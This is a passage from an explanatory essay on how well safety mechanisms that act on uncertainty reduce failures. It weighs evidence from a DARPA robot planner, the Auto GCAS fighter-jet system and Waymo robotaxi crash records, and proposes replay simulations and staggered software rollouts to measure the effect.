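The field results describe successful runs. *STEP* (2021), an earlier paper on the software, reports that a four-legged robot covered 420 meters of a lava tube in 24 minutes. For the final competition, Dixit and colleagues show pictures and planned paths from six difficult parts of the course and report that the robot crossed them safely. They don't count how often robots fell or got stuck, or compare the planner with one that ignores uncertainty.

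The competition score can't show whether the software reduced failures. The team scored 13 points and the top two teams scored 23 each (DARPA, 2021), but teams scored by finding objects, which also depends on detection, communication and strategy. Even a direct comparison would need many runs: if 10% of runs had a fall without the software and 5% had one with it, the team would need about 430 runs under each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

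### Fighter jets that pull up automatically

The US Air Force has better evidence for a simpler mechanism. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), one of the ASTM standard's examples, decides when to take over by comparing the aircraft's position and velocity with a stored terrain map (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). According to Defence Blog, it works even if the pilot is unconscious, and a conscious pilot can override it.

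The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* gives a higher count of 12 F-16s and three F-22s. One of the F-22 pilots became disoriented and lost control over Alaska in June 2020.

These cases are convincing even without a comparison group, because a jet diving at the ground with an unresponsive pilot would almost certainly crash if the system didn't intervene. But a count of saved aircraft doesn't include crashes the system failed to prevent or unnecessary maneuvers. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic pull-ups in tests without a failure. That supports a failure rate below about 0.2% in similar conditions, but it doesn't measure how often the system misses a real danger.

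The system is a supervisory override, much like the decision module in the Simplex architecture, and Doby's description includes no learned uncertainty estimate. Unlike many robots, the aircraft has a map of the terrain before takeoff and can usually escape by climbing. The pilots' survival is therefore strong evidence for overrides that use trusted data and a reliable recovery maneuver, but it doesn't show that a car could use a neural network's confidence to decide when to brake.

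### Robotaxi crash rates

Robotaxis rely on learned perception, and Waymo's have a good crash record. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes studies led by Waymo's researchers. Over 7.1 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than benchmarks for human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

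Insurance claims provide similar evidence. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Waymo still had 86% and 90% fewer, respectively, than recent cars with modern driver-assistance features.

These figures measure the whole service, and Waymo's cars differ from human drivers in many ways unrelated to uncertainty estimates. Alcohol and phones don't impair their driving, they have sensors on every side, and Waymo chooses where they drive. Suppose human drivers have 10 injury crashes over some distance and robotaxis have 2, an 80% reduction. Without their uncertainty handling, the same robotaxis might have had 2.1 crashes or 8, so we can't work out from the 80% figure how many crashes the uncertainty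 handling prevented.

We can't tell from the types of crash avoided whether acting on uncertainty reduced failures. A large reduction in crashes at intersections might come from cautious responses to uncertain forecasts, from obeying red lights, or from better sensors.

### Data that would isolate the effect

Analysts could check how reliable the warnings are by counting missed detections and false alarms. They would need logs of the uncertainty score throughout every trip, including uneventful ones, along with the threshold, the car's response and the outcome. The FAA already publishes similar data for satellite navigation every quarter, with errors, error bounds, alerts and lost availability for each site. In July 2026, the regulator NHTSA asked Tesla for comparable figures on its visibility monitor.

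Logs only record what happened with the response, so a company could estimate what would have happened without it by replaying recorded situations in simulation with the response switched off. Suppose a car slowed because of uncertainty in 1,000 situations. If the replays lead to 12 collisions with the response off and 2 with it on, the response prevented an estimated 10 collisions. Using the same situations for both runs removes differences in weather and traffic. But the simulated road users have to react realistically, including the driver behind, who may not expect the car to slow down.

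A company could test the mechanism on real roads by staggering a software release, updating a random half of its cars in each city first and the others later. If hard braking falls from 10 to 7 events per thousand miles in the updated cars and from 10 to 9 in the others, the update's estimated effect is a reduction of 2 events per thousand miles, because the rate fell by 1 without it. Waymo took two weeks to update its fleet after its construction-zone recall, so such a test may be easy to run if the company chooses the first cars at random. Delaying an urgent safety fix for an experiment would be harder to justify.

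Crashes are too rare to be the main outcome of such a test. If a robotaxi has one injury crash per million miles and a mechanism prevents a fifth of these crashes, the versions with and without it would each need to drive about 350 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Waymo's fleet had driven 200 million miles without a human driver by February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. A test that measured more frequent events, such as hard braking or near misses, would need far fewer miles. Engineers would still have to show that fewer of those events mean fewer crashes, since a car that responds to fewer of its warnings would also brake hard less often.
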